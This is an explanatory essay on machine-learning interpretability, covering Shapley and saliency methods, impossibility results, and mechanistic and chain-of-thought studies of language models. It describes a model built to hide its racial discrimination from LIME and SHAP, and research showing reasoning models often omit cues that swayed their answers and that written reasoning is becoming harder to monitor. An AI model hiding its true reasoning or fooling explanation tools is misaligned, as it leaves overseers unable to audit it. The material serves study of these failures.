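An engineer recognises the first term as ordinary elastic bending and the second as the stiffening of a beam that is bent a long way. If λ₁ is 2 and λ₂ is 0.1, the formula also implies that *u* peaks at *F* = 10 and then falls. She knows that pushing harder won't move the beam less, so she doesn't trust the formula beyond that point.

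If *F* is instead the hours a student spends preparing for an exam and *u* is the student's mark relative to the average, the equation is just as short, but nobody can say what its two terms stand for. Marks might fall after ten hours because tired students do worse, or because struggling students study longest. The engineer understood the beam from mechanics, which she knew before she saw the equation.

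Rowan and Doostan therefore propose that a learned model in the physical sciences is interpretable if scientists can derive it from basic physical principles, or if it supplies a measured component of a model they derived that way. By this definition, a long formula can be interpretable. One of their examples gives the energy stored in a stretched material and contains nested logarithms and exponentials. Engineers can't predict its behaviour at a glance, but they know what the quantity is and where it belongs in their theory, and they would know this even if a neural network computed it.

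This use of "interpretable" is narrower than most people's. Rowan and Doostan accept its odd implication that a newly discovered fundamental law isn't interpretable, because there is nothing more basic to derive it from. A computer scientist who calls the exam formula interpretable means only that she can follow the calculation. She is right, but it doesn't follow that she knows why marks rise and fall.

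The Rashomon set makes that inference riskier. In the intensive care example, one list used age and oxygen level, and the other used breathing rate and kidney function. Both were readable and almost equally accurate, so neither list's accuracy shows that its features matter more to the illness. Rudin says that a variable's importance in a purely predictive model doesn't reflect a causal relationship. She considers it an advantage that experts can choose whichever accurate model they find most interpretable, and for a hospital it may be. But a researcher who chooses the model that best fits her expectations can't then cite it as independent evidence for them.

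Rowan and Doostan still see a use for sparsity in discovery. Kepler's laws were simple enough for Newton to derive from his own theory, and the derivation helped confirm that theory. Scientists are much less likely to derive the exact function computed by a large neural network. Sparsity has this advantage only where a short formula might follow from a theory. Physicists often have reason to hope for such a theory, but doctors have little reason to expect anyone to derive a three-rule list about age and oxygen levels from the laws of biology.

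## How can one tell whether an explanation is true of the model?

People can't see how a deep network turns inputs into outputs by reading it, as they can with a short equation, so a claim such as "the network relied on the lower left of this X-ray" usually depends on a post-hoc method. Such a claim is hard to check because people use these methods when they don't already know how the model works.

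### Three ways of giving credit

Suppose a lender's model has one input, annual income. It gives one point for every €1,000 up to €50,000 and no points for income above that. An applicant who earns €80,000 scores 50, and the average score among past applicants is 35. How much did her income contribute?

The simplest saliency maps show the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when one input changes very slightly. The gradient for the applicant's income is zero, because earning slightly more or less would not affect her score.

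LIME fits its linear model to the outputs for many made-up inputs near the real one, giving the closest the most weight. If the made-up incomes all lie within a few thousand euros of hers, the fitted slope is zero. If they range from €20,000 to €140,000, some fall below €50,000 and the slope is positive. The slope therefore depends on how wide a range the user or the software chooses.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. Let *v(T)* be the model's average output when someone fixes the features in the set *T* at their actual values and leaves the others open. With *n* features, the credit for feature *i* is

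φᵢ = Σ [ |*T*|! (*n* − |*T*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*T* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*T*) ]

The sum covers every set *T* that leaves out feature *i*, including the empty set. The first bracket is the share of all possible orderings of the features in which exactly the features in *T* come before *i*. The second is the change in the average output when *i* joins *T*. A feature's credit is its average contribution over all the orderings. The credits always add up to the difference between this output and the average output. If income is the only feature, it gets the whole difference, 50 − 35 = 15 points.

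Zero and 15 are both correct. The gradient shows what a slight change in income would do, and the Shapley value shows how much her income raises her score above the average. Neither number is a clear claim about the model until someone states which question it answers. In *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations*, Mattioli, Petersen and colleagues (2025) find that even closely related saliency methods rest on different ideas of what an explanation is. Integrated Gradients, one of these methods, adds up gradients along a path from a reference input, such as an all-black image, to the real one, so its result is always relative to that reference.

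### Two features that are always equal

Calculating *v(T)* for Shapley values also requires choosing what values the absent features take. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, show why this choice matters with a model that has two features, each 0 or 1. In the data, the two features are always equal, and each value has probability one half. The model outputs the first feature. The case to explain is one in which both features are 1.

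One option is to draw the absent feature independently of the known one, so that it is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The other is to draw it conditionally, from only the cases that match the known feature, so that it is always 1.

| Features fixed at 1 | Average output, independent draw | Average output, conditional draw |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| First only | 1 | 1 |
| Second only | 0.5 | 1 |
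| Both | 1 | 1 |

There are two orders in which to add the features, so each has a weight of one half. With independent draws the credits are

φ₁ = ½(1 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 0.5) = 0.5

φ₂ = ½(0.5 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 1) = 0

With conditional draws they are

φ₁ = ½(1 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.25

φ₂ = ½(1 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.25

Both results are consistent with the formula, which divides up *v* but doesn't specify how to calculate it. Independent draws show how the output responds when someone changes one input and leaves the others alone, so the second feature gets no credit because the model never uses it. Conditional draws show how much knowing a feature's value helps predict the output. Either feature is enough to predict the output exactly, so they share the credit.

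Janzing and colleagues argue that independent draws are the right choice in general. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, think the choice depends on the purpose. They trained a model to predict death within five years from four features, which did not include body mass index. Conditional draws still gave body mass index some credit, because it correlates with features the model uses. That credit is false as a claim about what the model uses, but it could help someone who suspects that a model has reconstructed a sensitive feature, such as race, from others.

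Chen and colleagues also compared the two versions on loan data. They ranked each applicant's features by the credit each version assigned, then replaced them one at a time with average values. The predicted risk of default fell much further when they followed the ranking from independent draws. In another test, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, and conditional draws put more of the 40 near the top of the ranking. Their model had tended to use one gene from each correlated group, and conditional draws spread the credit across the group. This gives a laboratory a better list of genes to test, but it doesn't show which gene in a group matters. Janzing and colleagues therefore seem to be right when the claim is about the model.

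Researchers often call the version with independent draws "interventional", a name that can mislead. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) explains that the intervention is on the algorithm's inputs and ignores how the features cause one another in the world.

Independent draws also have a drawback: they test the model on cases that never occur, such as a first feature of 0 with a second of 1. Suppose one model outputs the first feature, another outputs the second, and a third multiplies them. All three give the same output in every real case, so no accuracy test on real data could distinguish them. Yet their credits when both features are 1 are (0.5, 0), (0, 0.5) and (0.25, 0.25). These credits reflect real differences between the models, but only in how they handle inputs that never occur.

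### Maps that don't depend on the network

A saliency map that highlights the lungs on a chest X-ray looks convincing to a doctor, but so would an outline of the lungs drawn without using the network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two tests for this problem.

The first test replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting with the layer nearest the output and working back towards the input. Each step destroyed more of what the network had learned, so a saliency map that depends on that learning should have changed. The second test compared the maps of a network trained on randomly shuffled labels with those of a network trained on the true labels. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM, which uses gradients to weight a late layer's responses, passed the tests. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, which produce sharper pictures,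 failed. Their maps changed little after the researchers randomised the later layers, and resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines shapes without any training.

The failures are strong evidence against a method, because a map that hardly changes when the network loses what it has learned can't explain what the network learned. Passing is much weaker evidence for one, because a method could pass by turning the weights into meaningless speckle that changes whenever the weights do.

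In *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, Oh and Jin (2026) point out that checking a map against what an expert would highlight works only if the model already tracks the phenomenon. If a network diagnoses pneumonia from lettering at the edge of the image, a faithful map will highlight the lettering, and an expert will mark it wrong and favour an unfaithful map that highlights the lungs.

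### When methods disagree

When there is no known correct explanation to check against, a user might try several methods and trust the results they share. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists and compared six attribution methods on the same models. They checked whether pairs of methods gave the same top features, in the same order and with the same signs. The methods often disagreed, and the data scientists had no principled way to decide between them. Some used the method they preferred or the result that matched their intuition.

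The gradient and the Shapley value for the lender's applicant differ by 15 points, but both are accurate, so disagreement doesn't prove that any of the methods is wrong. Two methods can also share a flaw, which means their agreement isn't proof of faithfulness. Disagreement does show that a statement such as "income was the most important feature" is incomplete on its own. Disagreement is a more serious problem when the person choosing the method has an interest in the answer, because she can run all six and report the most convenient result.

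### Models built to mislead

A developer can also tamper with the model itself. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) exploited the artificial inputs that both methods rely on. SHAP is the standard software for estimating Shapley values. In practice it usually draws absent features independently, so, like LIME, it tests the model on unrealistic combinations of features.

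Slack and colleagues trained a detector to tell real records from these artificial ones, and used it to switch between two models. On real records, the combined model discriminated, deciding by race in the case of data on criminal defendants, for example. On artificial records, it used an irrelevant feature. LIME and SHAP relied mostly on the model's outputs for artificial records, so their explanations often pointed to the irrelevant feature, although the deception worked less well on SHAP.

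*How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) shows that the same weakness affects a common scientific practice. Researchers in fields from biology to geoscience average the size of each feature's SHAP values over their data and discard the features with low averages. The paper constructs a function that clearly depends on a feature whose SHAP value is zero at every point in the data.

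For example, two clinics of equal size use four test kits. Clinic A uses kits 1 and 3 equally often, and clinic B uses kits 2 and 4. A model takes the kit and the clinic as inputs and returns a score.

| Kit | Clinic that uses it | Score for real patients | Score if someone switched the clinic entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | −1 | 3 |
| 2 | B | −1 | 3 |
| 3 | A | 1 | −3 |
| 4 | B | 1 | −3 |

For real patients, the kit alone determines the score, and knowing the clinic is no help in predicting it. Now take a patient with kit 1 at clinic A. The average score is 0. Fixing only the kit gives an average of (−1 + 3)/2 = 1, and fixing only the clinic gives (−1 + 3 + 1 − 3)/4 = 0. The patient's actual score is −1, so the credits are

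kit: ½(1 − 0) + ½(−1 − 0) = 0

clinic: ½(0 − 0) + ½(−1 − 1) = −1

The kit also gets zero credit for the other real patients. A researcher who dropped the kit would lose the only feature that predicts the score.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose fixing this by shuffling each column of the data separately before calculating the SHAP values. The shuffled data include combinations such as kit 1 at clinic B, and the average size of the kit's credit rises from 0 to 1. They prove that if a feature's credit is zero for every combination that shuffling could produce, the model's output doesn't depend on that feature for any of them. They also prove that a small average limits how much discarding the feature can matter, even when the software estimates the SHAP values badly.

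The guarantee covers only the decision to discard a feature. A large average may come from combinations that no patient will ever have, as it does for the kit. The guarantee also would not have protected the defendants in Slack and colleagues' example if an auditor had seen only explanations the developer had chosen.

### What the impossibility theorem rules out

These problems can arise even with honest developers and good software. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients, can fail at the basic task of working out how a model responds when one feature changes. A method is complete if the credits it assigns to features add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over a chosen baseline, such as the training data. It is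 linear if, whenever a model adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the credit it would get from its own function alone.

The theorem has two main assumptions. The first is that the feature can vary around its present value and the baseline includes some values outside the small range the user is asking about. The second is that the class of models is rich enough to combine whatever behaviour the user is asking about inside that range with straight-line pieces outside it. Ordinary neural networks of moderate size satisfy the second assumption.

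Suppose a user wants to know which of two behaviours a model has near a given case, such as a score that rises with income or one that falls. She can use any rule she likes, but only the attribution as evidence. Let sensitivity be the probability that her rule recognises a falling score, and specificity the probability that it recognises a rising one, each for the model on which the rule does worst. Under the two assumptions,

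sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

Tossing a coin gives ½ + ½ = 1, so in this worst-case sense she can't do better than guessing.

In the lender's model, for example, income got 15 points of credit because the applicant's score was 50 and the average was 35. Those two numbers don't determine how the score changes just above €80,000. In the original model it stays the same. In a second model it could fall by a point for each extra €1,000 around €80,000, with scores at other incomes adjusted to keep the average at 35, and in a third it could rise. All three models give income a credit of 15, so an applicant who reads "+15" as advice to earn more may be wrong. Linearity extends the argument to models with many inputs, because a model's output may depend on only one of them.

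The theorem is about the worst case, and attributions might be more reliable for a trained network. Bilodeau and colleagues address this in two ways. First, they analysed a simple family of curves, *ax*ⁿ − *x*, with *a* drawn from a normal distribution. Under certain conditions on the baseline, the attribution at *x* = 1 had the wrong sign between 25% and 50% of the time. Second, they trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five tabular and three image. For 20 cases per network, they moved features up and down by up to 10% of their range and recorded how the output changed. They then tested whether attributions could predict the direction of the change, or whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all.

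SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as random guessing in almost every test. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images. The image result counts less against these methods because the researchers treated each pixel as a separate feature. A doctor wants to know whether a network used a patch of lung or a line of lettering, and rarely asks about a single pixel.

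These results matter for how scientists already use the methods. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer drug trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility rules had no effect on patients' survival relative to the comparison group. Values near zero aren't enough to support that conclusion, though it may be true.

### What it leaves possible

If the model is linear, all the usual methods recover its behaviour. The gradient is also reliable for small enough changes, since it measures how the output responds to them. A user who can run the model can simply change the feature and look at the output.

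Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how often she would have to do this. Suppose the output can't change more than *L* times as fast as the feature. She wants to detect any change in output of at least ε as the feature moves over a distance δ. If she tries *n* random values, her chance of finding a real dependence is at least

1 − (1 − 2ε/(*L*δ))ⁿ

and she never reports one that doesn't exist. If *L* is 1, ε is 0.01 and δ is 0.05, each try has a 40% chance of success, and five tries have a 92% chance. The number rises steeply when features can vary together. For a watermark of ten pixels, Bilodeau and colleagues put it at about 20,000 runs of the model to get above 90%. A computer can often manage that, but not for every feature of a large image. The method also needs the limit *L*, because otherwise the output could jump and return between two of the tested values.

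The theorem rules out using one calculation to answer every question about a feature, but claims about a model can still be known. Someone who starts with a definite question can often answer it more directly, with a known error rate.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) reports that even for much simpler functions, a single group of correlated features makes it impossible to credit individual features faithfully. It proposes giving credit to groups instead, which also narrows the question from how much a pixel mattered to how much a patch mattered.

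### When one explanation carries information

Later work by Ulrike von Luxburg's group at Tübingen examines what a person learns about a model from the explanation of a single output. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) start with the set of all functions that the model might be, given what the person already knows. The model's output for one case rules out every function that gives a different output for that case, and the explanation then rules out those that would have had a different explanation. Günther and colleagues call an explanation informative if the set of remaining functions is less complex than before.

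Rademacher complexity measures how well a set of functions can fit random labels. To compute it, one picks *n* inputs at random, labels each +1 or −1 by coin toss, and finds the function in the set that best matches the labels. The complexity is the average of this best match over many repetitions. If an explanation doesn't lower the complexity of the set of functions the model could be, the model could still do almost anything on other inputs.

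For example, if a person knows that a score is a straight-line function of income, one score and one gradient determine the whole line. If the score could be any smooth curve, the gradient at €80,000 doesn't determine the score at any other income, because the curve can bend immediately on either side. Günther and colleagues prove similar results for other methods, including anchors and counterfactuals. An anchor is a rule, such as "income over €60,000", that covers the case and mostly leads to the same decision. A counterfactual is another case that gets a different decision.

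| Explanation | Not informative if the model could be | Informative if |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | any differentiable function | the gradient is limited in size and changes slowly |
| SHAP | a decision tree of any depth | the tree's depth is limited |
| Anchor | a tree of any depth, when the rule has exceptions | the depth is limited, or the rule has no exceptions |
| Counterfactual | a tree of any depth, or any continuous function | the depth is limited, or no closer case gets a different decision |

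The SHAP result is the most surprising, because SHAP uses the model's behaviour over much of the data, not just near one case. The result holds even for models that add up separate functions of each feature. SHAP recovers each feature's contribution exactly for such a model, but only at the case being explained, and the functions can do anything elsewhere if they are complicated enough. Interactions between features make explanation harder. Jessica Hullman, reporting on a 2023 talk by von Luxburg, describes an extension of Shapley values with terms for pairs, triples and larger groups of features. The extension recovers the model if it includes groups as large as the model's largest interaction, but 20 features already form 190 pairs and 1,140 triples.

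Günther and colleagues conclude that one can't deduce "any tangible information" from current local explanations unless the developer vouches that the model is simple or that the explanation is stable. They doubt that such explanations would be appropriate under the European Union's AI Act, which gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions.

This goes too far if it means that a person learns nothing. Suppose a rejected applicant is told that she would have got her loan with €10,000 more income. By their definition, this is uninformative if the bank's model could be any continuous function, yet she can act on it. She can't infer that €12,000 more would also be enough, because a sufficiently irregular model might reject her again. Günther and colleagues reply that an explanation method has to be judged over many cases, and that existing methods already rely on the model's behaviour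 beyond the case they explain. If explanations are judged that way, their result is important, because a regulator or a developer almost always wants to generalise.

It also suggests that a bank could fix this by guaranteeing that its model never lowers a score when income rises. The applicant could then safely infer that €12,000 is enough. Or the bank could state how far from her case the explanation remains stable. Günther and colleagues prove that knowing this can make a gradient informative.

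How much this matters for trained networks is an open question. A network could in principle compute almost any function, but training may favour fairly smooth ones, and Günther and colleagues cite accurate image classifiers with low curvature. They can't yet measure how much information an explanation carries, so they can't say how smooth a model must be for its gradients to be useful. They suspect that a model whose every output has a useful local explanation must already be simple. If they are right, explaining a model after training will work best in the cases where Rudin would already have people use an interpretable model.

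### Looking for a shortcut nobody suspects

Researchers usually don't know a model's mechanism, so they have nothing to check an explanation against. One solution is to build a model whose mechanism they do know. For example, they can add a mark to all the training images of one class, confirm that the network has learned to rely on the mark, and see whether an explanation method identifies it.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether feature attributions and two other kinds of explanation help users detect a misleading signal when they don't know in advance what it is. The methods were ineffective, especially when the signal was hard to see, such as a slight blur in the background. Feature attributions also sometimes suggested that a network relied on a signal when it did not.

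The two results are compatible. The lettering that explanation methods revealed in the COVID-19 X-rays was easy to see, and the researchers already had reason to look for a problem. A blur affects the whole background, and a map that highlights the background doesn't show which feature of it matters. Saliency maps can help people find a visible shortcut they have reason to suspect, but a normal-looking map is poor evidence that there is no shortcut.

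False alarms limit what one can conclude from a positive result. Suppose a method flags 90% of networks that rely on a watermark and 40% of those that don't. If 50 networks in 1,000 rely on one, the method will flag 45 of them and 380 of the other 950, so only about one flag in nine will be correct. A hospital can still use the flags as suspicions to test. It could remove the watermark from some images, add it to others, and see whether the diagnoses change.

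Tests with planted mechanisms are limited because researchers choose marks they can describe and control. A method that finds a bright tag in the corner of an image may miss a combination of texture and contrast that a network learned on its own. Passing such a test is good evidence that the method can find similar signals in similar networks, but weaker evidence that it works elsewhere.

### What a faithful attribution supports

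Suppose the two features that are always equal are a fever and a positive blood culture, and the model outputs 1 when the patient has a fever. An analyst draws absent features independently and reports credits of 0.5 for the fever and 0 for the culture. If she also changes each entry in turn and looks at the output, she is justified in believing that the model responds to the fever entry and ignores the culture. This is a definite claim about the model, and it is useful because it lets her predict that if doctors start giving patients a drug that lowers fever, the model will miss infections that the culture would have revealed.

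She isn't justified in believing that the infection is unrelated to the illness, because it may well be the cause, with the fever only a symptom. Oh and Jin argue that better methods would not solve this problem, even if the model were always right and the explanation perfectly faithful. Accuracy compares the model's outputs with what happens, and faithfulness compares the explanation with the model. Neither compares how the model works with how the disease works.

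## What can be known about how a language model reaches its answers?

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. A user who wants to know how it reached an answer could use a feature attribution to estimate how much each word of her prompt contributed, but this has the same problems as with any other model. She can also ask the model, which will write an account of its own reasoning. Researchers can also draw claims about the model from mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out which calculations inside a network produce its outputs.

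A language model's account of how it reached an answer can differ from what researchers find inside it. Researchers at Anthropic asked the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku for the sum of 36 and 59, and it correctly answered 95. When they asked how it had got there, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced the calculation inside the model and found that it had estimated the sum roughly, worked out the last digit separately, and combined the two.

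The written account describes a correct way to add, so a reader can use it to confirm that the answer is 95. It supports the claim about the prediction but is false as a claim about how the model reached it. Lindsey and colleagues point out that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to add by a different process, as training adjusted its weights to improve its answers. There is little reason to expect the model's explanation to match its method of adding.

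### Features and circuits

How the researchers arrived at their account determines whether it deserves more trust than the model's. Each layer of a language model contains many units, and each unit has an activation, a number that depends on the prompt. Most units respond to several unrelated things, probably because the model represents more concepts than it has units. Researchers therefore look for features, patterns of activation that correspond to something a person can recognise, such as Texas or a number ending in 6.

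A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that searches for such patterns. It approximates a layer's activations *x* by adding up patterns *d*₁, *d*₂ and so on, each multiplied by a strength *f*ᵢ that is zero or positive. Training minimises the average, over many texts, of

‖*x* − Σ *f*ᵢ*d*ᵢ‖² + λ Σ *f*ᵢ

The first term is the error of the approximation, and the second is a penalty that keeps most strengths at zero. Suppose a layer has two units and the autoencoder has learned the patterns (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.7, 0.7). It can reproduce the activations (0.7, 0.7) exactly with the pattern (0.7, 0.7) at strength 1, or with both of the others at strength 0.7. The penalty is λ for the single pattern and 1.4λ for the pair, so the autoencoder uses the single pattern. The language model might still treat those activations as two separate concepts, and the lower penalty doesn't show whether it does.

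A circuit is a part of the network that carries out a particular calculation. To find circuits, researchers often use a transcoder, which Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) describe as an imitation of a layer that has more units but activates fewer of them at a time. Unlike an autoencoder, which reconstructs a layer's activations, a transcoder reproduces what the layer computes from its input. Lindsey and colleagues trained one with 30 million units, called features, across all the layers of Claude 3.5 Haiku, and labelled features by reading texts that activated them. For each prompt they then drew an attribution graph, in which arrows show how features strengthen or weaken one another as the model produces its answer.

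In the graph for 36 + 59, one path runs from features for numbers near 36 and near 60 to a feature for sums near 92. Another runs from features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 to a feature for sums ending in 5. Together they favour 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

### Changing the model to test the account

An attribution graph describes the imitation and could be wrong about the original model. The researchers therefore tested their graphs by changing features' activations inside the original model and observing what happened. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9. This fits the claim that the last digit has its own path. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 9, the model answered 91, although adding 6 to 6 would have given 92. The experiment is better evidence for a separate path than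 for the details of how that path works.

A test on a different kind of text is more impressive. Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* with the year 1995. This is correct, because the journal was founded in 1960 and 1959 + 36 = 1995. The feature for adding 6 and 9 was active here too. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced it with the feature for adding 9 and 9, the model wrote 1998.

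The researchers also gave the model a medical case. A woman who was 30 weeks pregnant had severe pain in the upper right of her abdomen, a headache, high blood pressure and raised liver enzymes. Asked which other symptom to check for, the model suggested visual disturbances, which are a warning sign of preeclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy complication. The prompt didn't contain the word "preeclampsia", but features for it were active. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model instead suggested asking about decreased appetite, a symptom of the gallbladder and bile duct disorders that the model had also represented.

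That result justifies a fairly strong claim about the model on this prompt, because the answer changed in a medically sensible way when one intermediate step was missing. In a less clear case, about a man with fatigue, breathlessness and swollen ankles, the model suggested asking about chest pain, and the researchers couldn't tell from the graph whether the model was comparing two possible diagnoses.

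Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they have tried. They chose their published examples from these successes, and even those capture only a small fraction of what the model does. The method also takes as given which earlier words the model draws information from, so it can't explain why the model drew on those words. Researchers from five organisations, including Anthropic, have since reported on Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability research, that they replicated and extended the work. This shows that other people can use the method, but doesn't make it work on the remaining prompts.

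A failure to find something is also hard to interpret. In about half of the rhyming couplets the model wrote, the researchers found features for the planned rhyme before the second line began. In the others, the model may not have planned, or the transcoder may have lacked a feature for the planned word.

### Do models mention the hints they use?

Written reasoning is much easier to get than an attribution graph. Many models now write out a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps, before they answer. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought treated them as a way to interpret the model, as did 16 of 42 papers on medical AI.

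Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, tested whether models mention a cue that has changed their answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a cue, such as a statement that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is D. They kept only the cases where the model switched to the suggested answer because of the cue. Another language model then judged whether the chain of thought acknowledged the cue's influence. Merely repeating the professor's opinion didn't count. They compared ordinary models with reasoning models, which developers train to solve problems through long chains of thought.

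| Cue | Qwen reasoning model | Gemini reasoning model | DeepSeek-R1 | Best model without reasoning training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A professor's opinion | 47% | 68% | 59% | 13% |
| A black square beside the suggested answer | 17% | 35% | 25% | 3% |
| A long argument for the suggested answer | 16% | 47% | 34% | 2% |
| An answer falsely attributed to the model earlier | 10% | 0% | 6% | 0% |

When a user objected and asked "Are you sure?", every model acknowledged this cue close to 0% of the time. The reasoning models were more faithful on most cues, but a user who relied on their chains of thought would still have missed most of these influences.

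The percentages are rough because models changed 1% to 5% of their answers even without a cue. Reasoning models typically changed 10% to 30% of their answers with one. If a model changed 5% without a cue and 10% with one, half of the changes might have had nothing to do with the cue, so the model would have had nothing to acknowledge in those cases. Scores also vary with the measure. *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity*, which uses a different test, gives a Qwen reasoning model 81.7% on the professor cue and an ordinary Qwen model 43.9%.

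Whether a model acknowledges a hint also depends on the hint's content. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints in logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A model that reliably mentions misleading hints may not mention hints that helped it.

Chua and Evans suggest that training explains part of the difference between models. Developers of ordinary models often use a second model to score the whole response, including the reasoning, by how good it looks. DeepSeek-R1's developers mainly rewarded correct final answers. When Chua and Evans used GPT-4o as the scoring model, it tended to give higher scores to responses that hid the cue. This evidence is indirect because they had no access to the developers' scoring models, but it gives a reason not to reward chains of thought for sounding convincing.

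*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning a planted hint, because it can leave out one influence and still set out steps on which the answer depended. This is true, but a user who wants to know why the answer changed from A to D needs to know about the hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found that even without planted hints, on naturally worded questions, models sometimes had systematic biases that their reasoning didn't mention, or took illogical shortcuts to an answer. Reasoning models also did this, though less often than others.

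### When the model has to write

A model can copy an answer it has been given without writing anything down. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested what happens when a model does need to write out its reasoning. METR took mathematics questions that the models had got wrong in all ten attempts and added clues of varying difficulty. A correct answer then showed that the model had used the clue.

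Some clues were so hard that the models couldn't use them without a chain of thought. In 21,272 runs with such clues, METR found only three in which the model plausibly neither showed the steps of its reasoning nor mentioned the clue. Another model, given the question and the chain of thought but not the clue, identified 99.3% of the runs in which a clue was used, whether easy or hard, and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the others.

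METR counted a chain of thought as faithful in a relaxed sense if it contained every major step, even if it misdescribed where those steps came from. For example, a model given the clue "7 + 8 × 2" might write that it dreamed of multiplying 8 by 2, and then add 7 to get 23. This would count as faithful because the arithmetic shows how the model got the answer, even though the model made up the dream.

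These results are compatible with those of Chua and Evans. A chain of thought is poor evidence that nothing else influenced an answer, but good evidence about calculations that the model can't do without writing. It could therefore become less informative as models learn to do more before they write. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that the written reasoning of its models had become harder to monitor. Outside researchers often see only a summary of what the newest commercial models write, so they can't check whether the full text was faithful.

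### Many explanations of one small network

Researchers can look inside a model instead of relying on its own account, but several internal explanations may fit the same evidence. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) examined networks small enough to test every candidate circuit. One network had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise.

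A network can compute XOR from simpler steps in several ways. It can check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. It can also check whether only the first input is 1, check whether only the second is, and accept either case. These methods always give the same output, so we can only tell which one a network uses by looking at its intermediate steps.

Reading those steps requires a choice. Suppose a hidden unit simply adds the two inputs:

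| Inputs | Activation | Reading if the cut-off is 0.5 | Reading if the cut-off is 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The unit computes "at least one" with the lower cut-off and "both" with the higher one. Other units rule out some readings but still leave more than one. Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that each reproduced the network's outputs perfectly with the rest of the network removed. These circuits had an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each.

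They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate methods and looking for units that matched their steps. They tested these matches with interventions, checking that a change to a step in the method and the corresponding change in the network always had the same effect on the output. Both methods passed, in 159 places in total. This is worrying for mechanistic interpretability because interventions are its strongest form of evidence.

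Larger networks made the problem worse. As the hidden layers widened from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, at least up to four tasks, but didn't remove the problem. In part of a bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the researchers still found 3,209 valid circuits.

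Nobody can search a language model this thoroughly, and Méloux and colleagues accept that large models may behave differently. They argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears at that scale has to show why. Their result means that a successful intervention supports what the surviving explanations have in common, not every detail of the one a researcher tested. The finding about addition could still be right, since many of the rival explanations of a language model might agree that the last digit has a separate path.

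In 2025 researchers fitted sparse autoencoders to language models with random weights and found features that seemed about as easy to interpret as those from trained models. A random network has learned nothing, so the readable patterns must come from the text and the autoencoder. A clear label like "Texas" therefore isn't evidence that the model uses the feature, and interventions are needed to test whether it does. In the same year, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported disappointing results for sparse autoencoders on practical tasks. For example, a simple classifier trained directly on the model's activations was better at detecting harmful requests. That counts against using the autoencoder as a detector, but the classifier doesn't explain how the model produces its answers.

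### Representations that a model can put into words

Most of this work studies one prompt or one task at a time. In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues made a much broader claim about Anthropic's models in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They argued that a small set of internal representations has a special role because the model can report them and use them in many kinds of reasoning.

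They found this set, which they call the J-space, with a tool called the Jacobian lens. According to *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026), a summary of the work, the lens measures each activation's effect on what the model eventually writes, averaged over many contexts. It is designed to show which concepts the model is ready to express at a given moment, even if it never expresses them.

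Anthropic reports that once "France" is active in a model's J-space, the model can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. When the researchers prevented a model from using its J-space, it could still converse normally but lost what Anthropic calls its higher-order cognitive functions. Fluent speech, grammar and the recall of simple facts mostly didn't depend on the J-space.

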